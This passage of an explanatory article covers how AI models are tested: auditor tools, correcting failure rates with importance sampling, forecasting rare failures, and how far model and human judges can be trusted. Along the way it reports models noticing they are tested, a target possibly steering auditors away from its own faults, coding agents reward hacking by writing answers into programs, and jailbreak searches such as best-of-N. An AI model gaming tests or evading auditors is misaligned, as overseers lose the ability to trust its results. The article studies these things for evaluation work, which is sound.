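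Making many attempts finds more misbehaviour partly because the auditor strays from the seed instruction. By the fourth attempt, its faithfulness to that instruction had fallen to about 0.5 or less. Among attempts on Sonnet 4.6 that stayed close to the instruction, the most concerning ones scored 0.36, almost the same as the refined audits' 0.35. Ahlqvist and colleagues still recommend more attempts to testers who want to find as much misbehaviour as possible, because current models seldom appear to game their tests. They recommend critique refinement to testers who worry that the target is gaming the test.

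### The target as critic and judge

In critique refinement, copies of the target criticise the test and choose between versions, and another copy then judges whether the result is realistic. The method might therefore only be fitting tests to one model's preferences. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. Both techniques still beat ordinary Petri, and combining them still worked best.

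One of the researchers also rated 65 transcripts by hand for stated awareness of being tested, in nearly all cases without knowing which model or method had produced them. The ratings averaged 0.45 for ordinary audits and 0.14 for refined ones. This supports the claim that targets mention tests less often in refined audits, but a human rater cannot detect unstated awareness.

Replacing one judge model with another does not help if both share a mistaken idea of deployment. If they all treat harmful requests as a sign of a test, their criticism will push the generated tests towards polite, routine conversations. Real transcripts provide an independent standard for comparison, but only for the kinds of use they contain.

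The method also gives the target some control over how it is tested. A target could hide a fault by recommending changes that steer the auditor away from it and describing them as improvements in realism. Ahlqvist and colleagues did not test for such collusion, but they saw no sign of it and expect that people could detect it in current and near-future models. A tester could reduce the risk by having an unrelated model write the critiques, though the tests might be less realistic if that model is worse at spotting signs of a test.

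### Real conversations and live websites

A tester can avoid inventing most of the conversation by reusing a real one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes having a new model continue conversations that users had with an earlier one. The news site Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 put the probability of being in a test at 99.72% for OpenAI's traditional evaluations, 5.12% for the simulated deployment and 5.38% for real traffic. By this measure, the simulation closely resembles real use. However, the method can cover only situations that users have already brought to a model, so it misses many of the rare and dangerous ones that auditors try to construct.

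Agents that use the web are also hard to test realistically, because the most realistic setting is a real website, where mistakes affect other people. If the booking assistant had to check an airline's website for strike notices, a cautious tester would supply a copy of the site, and a dead link or an old date could be enough to show the assistant that it was being tested.

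## What a generated failure says about failure rates

Even if every generated test could pass for a real conversation, some kinds of conversation may be far more common in the generated set than in ordinary use. The failure rate on generated tests can then differ greatly from the rate in use, as in the earlier timeout example.

Suppose the booking assistant's generator has learned to include payment errors in 60% of its tests because they cause failures. Payment errors occur in only 0.5% of real sessions. The assistant falsely confirms a booking in 50% of sessions with a payment error and in 0.1% of other sessions.

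| | Failures after payment errors | Failures in other sessions | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests | 60% × 50% = 30% | 40% × 0.1% = 0.04% | About 30% |
| Real sessions | 0.5% × 50% = 0.25% | 99.5% × 0.1% ≈ 0.1% | About 0.35% |

The assistant behaves the same way in both rows. Only the mix of sessions differs, but that changes the overall rate by a factor of 86.

### Correcting for the mixture

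If the tester knows both mixtures, the correction is simple. Let *D*(*k*) be the share of real sessions that are of kind *k*, and *F*(*k*) the assistant's failure rate in sessions of that kind. Then

failure rate in use = Σ *D*(*k*) *F*(*k*)

The tester can also apply the correction to each test separately. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the generator produces input *x*, and *D*(*x*) the probability that *x* occurs in use. For *n* tests, the estimate is

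(1/*n*) Σ [*D*(*xᵢ*)/*G*(*xᵢ*)] *V*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

where *V* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the booking example, a failure after a payment error has a weight of 0.005/0.6, or 1/120, because the generator produces these sessions 120 times too often. A failure in any other session has a weight of 0.995/0.4, or about 2.5.

To use the formula, the tester must know how common each kind of session is in real use. The payment system's records would show this for payment errors, but someone would have to read or classify conversations to count impatient customers. The tests of each kind must also be as hard as the real sessions of that kind. If simulated customers press the assistant harder than real ones do, and the assistant fails in only 10% of real payment errors, the corrected estimate of 0.35% is still higher than the true rate of 0.15%. Finally, the generator must sometimes produce every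 kind of session in which the assistant fails. If it never writes a group booking, the estimate will omit the failures that group bookings cause, whatever weights the tester uses.

The estimate is also unstable when the generator produces too few tests of some kinds. In 1,000 generated tests, about 400 would have no payment error. Two times out of three, the assistant would pass all 400, and the corrected estimate would be about 0.25%. A single failure among those 400 would raise it to about 0.5%.

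### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester samples from a distribution in which failures are more common, then weights the results to estimate the failure rate under the original distribution. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used this method in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) to test a simulated car that had to avoid the walls of a track and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. They knew the distribution of starting situations because a program generated the tracks and they drew the humanoid's starting poses from a fixed distribution.

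They show that the most accurate estimate comes from choosing each situation *x* with a probability proportional to

*D*(*x*) √*f*(*x*)

where *f*(*x*) is the probability of failure in that situation. For the booking assistant, this rule puts payment errors in about 10% of tests. The tester would then need about a third as many tests as with randomly chosen real sessions to get an equally accurate estimate. With payment errors in 60% of tests, the tester would need about 70% as many. A generator that concentrates on failures is therefore not the best one for estimating how often they happen.

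*f* is unknown, however, and failures may be too rare to learn it from. One humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts, after only 300,000 attempts in training. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a failure predictor on data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which had fallen much more often. The method works only if the earlier versions failed in similar situations. It still works if the predictor greatly overestimates the final agent's risk, as long as the predicted risks of different situations are in the right proportions.

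| Number of attempts needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate by random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The upper two rows give the median over five agents. The lower two give the number of attempts needed for an estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The predictor helped much less with estimating the rate than with finding a failure. To find one failure, it only has to identify one dangerous situation, but an accurate rate requires tests of all of them. If the predictor wrongly treats a dangerous situation as safe, the tests will seldom include it and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and using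 the estimate from those if they find several failures, which at most doubles the number of attempts.

Language models add another source of chance, because a model may answer one request safely thousands of times and then fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, therefore apply importance sampling to the responses. They alter the target's internal activity to make harmful responses more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful response by

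*p*(*y* | *x*)/*q*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p* is the original model's probability of writing response *y* to request *x*, and *q* is the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version writes a certain response once in 10 attempts and the original once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model.

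Angell and colleagues also show that testing one response per request can miss most of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to several small models. With one response per request, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

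The wording of a request mattered just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from less than one in a million to 19% for the worst rewording. So a precise figure for one wording is a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of customers ask the same thing in their own words. The researchers used existing sets of requests and left modeling what users really ask to future work.

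Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling worked better than extrapolating from a model's internal activity, and that both beat plain sampling. Failure rates are harder to estimate when a failure can take many forms. EleutherAI's *Reward hacking indicators* reports this problem with rare cheating, because so many different texts count as cheating.

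*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a forum post, also describes learning from a weaker system. The writer mixes a small Qwen model with a version of it that no longer tends to refuse. The logarithm of the failure probability falls roughly linearly as the share of the original model grows, so the writer measures failure rates in mixtures where failures are common and extends the line to estimate the rate for the original model.

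### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A test of 1,000 requests may find no failures in a model that will soon answer millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict what will happen at the larger scale. They start from each request's *elicitation probability*, the probability *p*(*x*) that the target's response to request *x* shows the behaviour. (This differs from Bloom's elicitation rate, which is a share of scenarios.) From these probabilities they define three measures of risk for *n* requests:

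- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* requests.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the target answers each request once, or 1 − Π(1 − *p*(*xᵢ*)).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no request is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 customers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of receiving a false confirmation, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

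The forecast relies on a regularity in the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the share of requests that score above *ψ*, written *S*(*ψ*), approximately obeys

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The rule implies that each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −log *p* for the most dangerous request by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 2:

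| Number of requests | −log *p* of the most dangerous request | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A tester who tried only 1,000 requests would have found none that fails more than about 2% of the time, but could still forecast that a larger deployment will include one that fails often.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts for worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce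 one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment that sampled whole responses also gave accurate forecasts.

All of this assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and the experiments don't cover cases where the distributions differ. A generator that searches for failures deliberately breaks this assumption. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong kinds of request. Their forecasts are therefore better suited to a sample of past conversations, although people who want to misuse a model may change their requests once they learn what works.

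### The propensity bound

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory that trains investigators like those described earlier, developed a criterion in 2025 that connects the search for a failure to its probability. According to Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, rare behaviours gave these investigators too little reward to learn from. If the target shows a behaviour once in 10,000 responses, almost every prompt gets no reward.

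The *propensity bound* solves this with a second model, the proposal model, which shows the behaviour more readily. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which adopts the method, explains how it scores a prompt *x*. The proposal model writes a response *y*, and the investigator receives the reward

*S*(*x*, *y*) + log(*p*(*y* | *x*)/*q*(*y* | *x*))

Here *S*(*x*, *y*) is the judge's score for how well the response fits the description, *p* is the target's probability of writing that response, and *q* is the proposal model's. The second term is very negative if the target would hardly ever write the response. An investigator can therefore increase its reward by making the failure more likely, even before the target has failed once.

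The reward is a bound because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality):

E*q*[*S* + log(*p*/*q*)] ≤ log E*q*[(*p*/*q*) exp(*S*)] = log E*p*[exp(*S*)]

E*q* is the average over the proposal model's responses, and E*p* is the average over the target's. The right-hand side rises if the target's responses show the behaviour more often or more strongly. *3b1b Talent*, a 3Blue1Brown page on Transluce's work, accordingly describes the method as a lower bound on "how often and how much" responses meet a stated criterion.

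Suppose that *S* is 0 for a false confirmation and very negative for anything else, so that the right-hand side is the logarithm of the booking assistant's failure probability. After one prompt, the assistant writes one false confirmation with probability 0.0001 and another with probability 0.0004. The proposal model writes each half the time. The average reward is then log 0.0004, which implies that the assistant fails at least 4 times in 10,000, and the true rate is 5 in 10,000. If the proposal model wrote only the rarer sentence, the bound would be 1 in 10,000, which is still correct but less useful.

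Transluce has used the method on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and found some that encouraged self-harm in response to seemingly ordinary prompts. But the bound applies to one prompt at a time, and Schwettmann points out that these methods do not show how likely such a situation is in the real world. Testers need data from real users, or a realistic simulation of them, to estimate that likelihood.

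### How the auditor's settings change the score

Testers who use Petri or Bloom usually cannot apply the correction for the mixture, because nobody knows how often real users would create the situations that the auditor invents. Their scores also depend on how they set up the auditor. Slater and colleagues measured this effect in the Petri study described earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 served as auditors, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets, which makes four pairs. The targets were coding agents, and the tests covered three behaviours:

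- In *harmful compliance*, the agent follows a harmful instruction that is hidden among ordinary tasks.
- In *reward hacking*, the agent makes a project's checks report success without doing the work.
- In *sycophancy*, the agent endorses a faulty code change because the user presses it to.

Some auditors received only a description of the behaviour. Others also received either a real codebase to draw on, or the abstract of a related benchmark together with transcripts of the target attempting it. The researchers ran 20 audits in almost every condition, and a panel of three models scored each from 1 to 10. The average scores for reward hacking were:

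| Auditor and target | Description only | With a codebase | With abstract and transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, testing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, testing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok, testing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok, testing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

In the last row, the score ranges from almost the lowest possible to almost the highest, even though the auditor, target, behaviour and judges stay the same. The codebase clearly lowered scores in the two pairs with Grok as the auditor. In the other two, scores were already too low to fall much.

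The abstract alone produced most of the increase. The transcripts seemed to add a little, mainly when Grok was the target. Slater and colleagues had expected them to help by showing the auditor how the target tends to behave.

There are at least two possible reasons why the codebase lowered scores. It may have limited the auditor to a setting that gave the target fewer opportunities to cheat, or the target may cheat less when a project looks real. The judges' realism ratings rose noticeably in only two pairs, the same two in which reward hacking clearly fell. This fits the second explanation, but the auditor may also have written less tempting tests in those pairs.

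The researchers then repeated the experiment using the instructions and codebase library from Kissane and colleagues' study. The library lowered scores in three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer raised them. When the researchers used that study's yes-or-no scoring, neither effect was statistically significant.

For the other two behaviours, neither resource had a consistent effect, but the choice of resources could change how models compared. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek scored 5.7 for sycophancy and Grok 3.4. With the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0. The second gap could be due to chance, but a tester who ran only the audits with the codebase would have had no reason to call DeepSeek more sycophantic. In the tests for harmful compliance, OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from auditing unless it had the codebase, so the researchers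 excluded its audits from that analysis.

Gupta and colleagues found similar effects in Bloom. They ran the same scenarios with each of four models as the auditor, using targets they had instructed to show odd traits, such as becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the instructed model scored only about one point higher on this trait than the ordinary model, compared with about six points higher with the other auditors. A tester who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the instruction hardly worked.

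The researchers also checked whether four Claude models ranked in the same order across different settings. Each model judged sets of options, such as poems, in which one option was linked to that model, and the rankings were based on how often each model favoured its linked option. Kendall's *W* measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings.

| Setting that the researchers varied | Kendall's *W* | Probability of at least this much agreement by chance |
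|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 0.66 | 2% |
| Length of the conversation | 0.63 | 6% |
| The auditor's reasoning effort | 0.38 | 21% |

Gupta and colleagues call the rankings mostly robust to the first two settings. With only four models, though, the evidence for conversation length is borderline, and the agreement across levels of reasoning effort could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rank was more stable, since it showed the least bias in nearly every configuration. Gupta and colleagues advise testers always to publish Bloom's results with the configuration that produced them.

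Running more audits does not remove this problem. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran each target on 181 seed instructions with two auditors and scored every transcript with three judges, for 1,086 scores per target. The absolute scores still depend on the largely arbitrary mix of seed instructions. The published margins of error show how much the averages might vary by chance, but not how much they would change with a different set of seeds.

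### What the tester can claim

Suppose the tester runs 50 generated scenarios about payment errors and the assistant falsely confirms a booking in 12 of them. A single verified transcript proves that the assistant can make this mistake, regardless of the mix of tests. The mistake matters to customers only if the situation can arise in use, so the tester should check that the real payment system can return the same error. Passing all 50 would have been less conclusive, because an assistant that fails in 6% of such scenarios has about a 5% chance of passing them all.

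The tester can also compare two versions of the assistant, as long as the scenarios, auditor, judge and settings stay the same. The result applies to that configuration, and given Slater and colleagues' findings, it would be sensible to repeat the comparison with a second auditor. Testers can use the same approach to learn what causes a behaviour. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues measured how 12 features of a model's surroundings affect its unsanctioned behaviour. They didn't need to know how common those surroundings are.

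To estimate how many customers will receive a false confirmation, the tester needs to know how the assistant is used, and must update the estimate when that changes. If the airline switches to a less reliable payment provider and payment errors rise from 0.5% to 1% of sessions, the failure rate in the original example rises from 0.35% to 0.6%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

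## Why people still judge the outcomes

Before a tester can report that the booking assistant falsely confirmed 12 of 50 bookings, somebody has to decide that those 12 replies were false confirmations. A model can now do much of this reading, but a transcript often calls for several decisions, and models make some of them better than others. Suppose the payment system fails and the assistant tells the customer, "I've put your request through." The tester then has four things to decide:

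- Is the reply a failure? People may disagree about whether it implies a booking.
- How serious is it? A customer who is only planning a trip may lose nothing, while one who leaves for the airport may lose a holiday.
- Was the test fair? If the simulated payment system returned a bare code with no explanation, the assistant may have had no way to know that the payment had failed.
- Was this kind of test worth running? If the airline's real payment system cannot fail in this way, no customer will ever get this reply.

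### Recognising failures

To check Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the transcripts in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. These two probably had an advantage, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions after seeing where those models went wrong.

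Opus and the researchers agreed best at the two ends of the 10-point scale and less well in the middle. The few large disagreements came from very technical transcripts and from borderline behaviour. This level of agreement is good enough for finding blatant failures but less reassuring for measuring an elicitation rate, because the difference between a 6 and a 7 decides whether a transcript counts. The forty transcripts also included only three or four per behaviour, too few to show whether the judge spots flattery as well as it spots sabotage.

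In another check, on nine of ten traits, Bloom gave clearly higher scores to models instructed to show an odd trait than to ordinary copies of them. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read those transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often, so the judge's similar scores were accurate.

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, compares a model judge with people on 500 responses:

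| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. In all 43, the target clearly refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative, so the judge seems to have flagged them because of their topic.

Model judges can also recognise blatant cheating. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked coding agents to improve on the best published results for scientific benchmarks. In a pilot study, the agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by writing the final answers directly into the program. Judges from three model families later flagged every known case, although a trick that nobody had noticed could not count against them. People who spot-checked some clean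 runs also agreed with the judges.

### A label can follow its rule and still mislead

Some judges are simple programs that look for a pattern in the record of what an agent did. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested such programs by giving agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. In one case, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, but the agent used 6 without comment and reached the right answer.

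In one test, a calculator gave an agent a wrong result, and the agent silently corrected it. One program recorded that the error had not spread. Another recorded that the agent had not checked the result, because that program counted only a repeat of the same calculation as a check. Both labels followed their rules, but anyone who saw only the second would wrongly conclude that the agent had trusted the calculator. Agents silently corrected roughly 10% to 85% of the errors whose effect the programs could trace, depending on the model.

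One of the researchers reviewed 90 of the records. The researcher agreed with all 67 of the automatic labels reviewed for whether the final answer was correct, but with only 67 of 81 (83%) for whether the agent had checked its work. A program that always answered "no" to the second question would have agreed with the researcher 93% of the time, because the researcher found no checking in 75 of the 81 cases. Most of the mistakes credited agents with checking they had not done, typically when an agent was stuck in a loop and kept repeating a calculation. The researcher could see the automatic labels and often confirmed them all in one step, so even these figures may overstate the labels' accuracy.

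### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge catches every false confirmation by the booking assistant and wrongly flags only 2% of acceptable conversations. If 1% of 10,000 conversations contain a real failure, it produces these results:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 298 |

The judge classifies 98% of the conversations correctly, but about two-thirds of its flags are false. Acceptable conversations far outnumber real failures, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false flags than correct ones. If the judge wrongly flagged 14% of acceptable conversations, as the judge in *SARSteer* did with safe responses, more than 90% of its flags would be false.

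Searching makes this worse. Suppose a generator makes 100 attempts at each scenario, and the tester counts the scenario as a failure if the judge flags any of them. Even an assistant that never makes a false confirmation would then "fail" in 87% of scenarios, because 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. (This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next.)

A generator that learns can make this worse through the reward hacking described earlier. The 2% is an average over ordinary conversations, and the generator will concentrate on any kind of reply that the judge almost always misreads. The effect is strongest when the assistant is good, because there are few real failures to find. A judge's accuracy on ordinary conversations therefore does not reliably predict its accuracy on the cases a search returns.

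*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides the largest set of human labels on this point. The researchers attacked four open models with several methods and kept the responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, they found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so more than three-quarters of the flags were false. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common, which fits the counts.)

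The researchers then gave four other judges an even mixture of harmful and harmless responses from this set. On average, the judges scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. They would do better on all responses, since this set leaves out the plain refusals that the first judge had already passed. They were also specialised safety models from 2024 or earlier, so the result does not measure the error rate of the strongest judges of 2026. Stronger judges still make the same kind of mistake, as the Commonwealth Bank's researchers found with Claude Opus 4.8.

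The best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the request and keeps the response that the judge scores as most harmful. This is the 100-attempt example on a larger scale, and a single flagged response from this attack was weak evidence of a real failure. For several of the attacks, neither the judges' scores nor the harm that people saw in the responses rose consistently as the search went on.

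Adding more judges did not solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the four judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with people. When three judges were wrong about a response, the fourth was usually wrong too.

Picking the judge that looks strictest doesn't fix the problem either. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several messages, compares two judges' verdicts with people's. One judge flagged many harmless answers, while the other raised far fewer false alarms but agreed less with people overall. When the researchers tried two newer judges on the same responses, the attack success rates differed by about 30% on each of two targets.

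A tester can correct for false alarms by having people read a sample of the flagged responses. If a search flags failures in 60% of scenarios and people confirm a third of the sample, the corrected figure is 20%. The sample has to come from the same search, because a different generator will produce different false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends gathering several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

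People must also read conversations that the judge passed, because this correction does not address the failures that the judge misses. This is slow when failures are rare. A tester who reads 300 of these conversations at random and finds no failures can conclude only that the failure rate among all the passed conversations is probably below 1%.

### Seriousness, fairness and choice of category

A model can apply a written scale of seriousness, but someone has to choose the scale first, and the right one depends on who will act on the results. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) showed the same test results for a shopping assistant to four practitioners who work on responsible AI and evaluation in online retail. One looked at severity before frequency, another started with the most common kind of failure, and a third gave priority to privacy, fairness and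 breaches of policy, which their team would escalate however rare they were.

In an earlier part of the study, 71 students tested the assistant both with and without AI help, which included a model that flagged possible failures and gave each a risk level. The students' severity ratings matched the model's on 81% of the flagged exchanges. They rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical with help, compared with 14% without. The help may have helped them find worse failures, or the model's labels may have influenced their ratings, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

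Models and programs can together settle some questions about whether a test is fair. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) tested coding agents that fix bugs in conversation with a simulated user. In one task, the agent correctly converted battery voltages into percentages but failed the test because its function had a different name from the one in the official fix. In such cases, a judge model could propose a rewritten test. The new test had to pass on the agent's code, still fail on the original faulty code and break nothing else. A second model then had to agree that it checked the same behaviour. Of these proposals, 51.2% met all the conditions. Most of the rejected proposals failed when the program ran the tests, so a model's opinion that the agent's solution was "equivalent" was not enough.

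It is harder to decide whether a task gives the target enough information to succeed. Wu and colleagues had a model review all 72 of their tasks for this, but a person read its findings, chose the revisions and decided which tasks to keep. For *π-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, experts carried out each task and wrote a reference solution. They also checked that the list of requirements was complete and contained nothing unnecessary.

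Unfairness can also come from the software around the target. In a second experiment by Adeniji and colleagues, agents answered chemistry questions. One model would have scored 52% on its final answers alone. But the server had often failed to recognise the model's requests to use a tool and returned them as ordinary text. On the runs that the server handled correctly, the model scored 97%.

Gupta and colleagues have Bloom's judge score each test for realism and validity, so that testers can remove the poor ones. In one set of 150 conversations, removing them slightly raised the elicitation rate. This filtering is a useful first pass, but a judge that misunderstands the behaviour could easily misjudge whether a test of it is valid.

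Whether a category is worth testing often depends on facts that aren't in any transcript. For the booking assistant, these include how often payments fail, what the airline promises in its contract and whether customers can reach a person for help. A model can propose categories, and may well include some that the tester missed, but someone with access to these facts still has to choose which ones to test.

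### Standards that change as people read

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often don't know their standard until they have read some outputs, so a tester may not be able to write it down once and leave the rest to a judge. Nine practitioners used the tool EvalGen to build automatic checks for a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other things in tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria and wrote several possible checks for each. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their marks.

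The practitioners changed their criteria as they read outputs, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Some added a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they had not thought of, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

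Adding a criterion usually means that the tester has learned something about how the target can fail. Relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" may also be sensible, but it could mean that the tester has become used to the target's mistakes. For example, a tester who has read a booking assistant's message "I've put your request through" fifty times may stop noticing that customers could mistake it for a confirmation.

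Drift causes particular trouble for automated generation. Suppose the tester trains a generator overnight with a judge that accepts this phrase, then decides in the morning that the phrase is a failure. The training didn't reward the generator for finding conversations that produce it. The tester must judge the old transcripts again and probably retrain the generator, and failure rates from before and after the change are not comparable.

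Such a change can be large. After reviewing records by hand, Adeniji and colleagues revised the program that decided whether a calculator error had spread. For one model, the number of errors the program could not classify fell from 56 to 6 out of 155, although the agents' behaviour had not changed.

After each batch of evaluations, Wu and colleagues read through the sessions and add rules for any new kind of problem to their audit checklist, which takes one person about a day. An auditing model then applies the 13-item list. One item covers an agent that finds the official fix in the project's history, and another covers a judge that reports a pass without a trustworthy test result. A score can stand despite a listed problem, for instance if the framework blocked an attempt to cheat.

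### The case against relying on people

People are not a reliable standard either. Adeniji and colleagues also had two annotators read 40 records without seeing any of the automatic labels. Both agreed with the program on every final answer. But their agreement with each other on whether the agent had checked its work was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was no higher than the best agreement between a person and the program. The low agreement seems to come from the question itself, since people have no shared idea of what counts as checking.

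People judge outcomes better when the question is clearer. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-level scale with a written definition of each level, and those hired for the work first had to pass a quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired raters' judgements and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. The question was clearer partly because the scale measured whether the target was willing to help, not whether its help would work, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it would not run.

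People also tire and lose track of their own rules. Some of the practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study stopped after grading ten outputs. Three found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind, and one twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. Several admitted that a program would do better on some criteria, such as counting words. Gupta and colleagues had AI models score the same 50 transcripts five times each. The Claude models almost never changed a score, though consistent scores can still be wrong, and GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. Reading harmful material all day can also distress people, which is one reason for automating the work.

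Length and difficulty are probably the most serious objections to human judging. The agents in UserSWE processed on average between 14 and 69 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task, which is more than anyone will read. Even someone who read it all might not be able to tell whether an expert's solution is right. Model judges may not be able to either, so it is better to run the code or check the database where possible.

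Another option is to have a second model check the first. In UserSWE, one model wrote each verdict together with the simulated user's next message, and a model from another company could rewrite them before they took effect. The second model did so in 40.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of the decisions it reviewed, and Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%. Each was reviewing the other's work, so the gap could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is the stricter reviewer or that Opus 5 makes more mistakes as a judge. Human verdicts on a sample of the same cases could show which explanation is right.

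These objections are good reasons not to have people judge everything, but weaker reasons to stop using people altogether, because every estimate of a judge's accuracy in this section relies on a person having read some of the transcripts.

### What practitioners wanted to keep

Park and colleagues designed their system with three practitioners over 15 meetings in four months. Together they worked out which parts of testing to hand over to a model:

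| Activity | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to send to the target | A model suggests, a person decides |
| Reading the reply and deciding what to try next | A person |
| Identifying failures | A model flags them, a person confirms or dismisses |
| Writing the report | A model drafts it, a person edits and submits it |
| Grouping the findings from many tests | A model |
| Deciding which findings matter | A person |

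The 71 students then tried most of this arrangement, but they had less control in practice than in theory. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. When the model flagged a failure, they chose the same category as the model 96% of the time. One student said they had not spent much time thinking about the reports when the AI was helping.

The students did not accept all of the model's judgments. It flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, but they counted only 51 attacks as successful. Some complained that it flagged harmless replies, while others were grateful that it caught problems they had missed. The students were mostly beginners with 12 minutes for each condition, and the model was an older one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off. Experienced testers with more time might have been more critical. Still, people who have the final say may not exercise it if the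 model's verdict is already on the screen. A simple precaution is to have them record their own verdict before they see the model's.

The four practitioners who later reviewed the results wanted to know what the tests had covered, who had run them, and what the broad label "safety" included. They also wanted to be able to repeat a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. One described a team in which people first identify the areas of concern, and testers then write many variations of each test. Generated tests would add to that collection, but people would still define the concerns and interpret the results.

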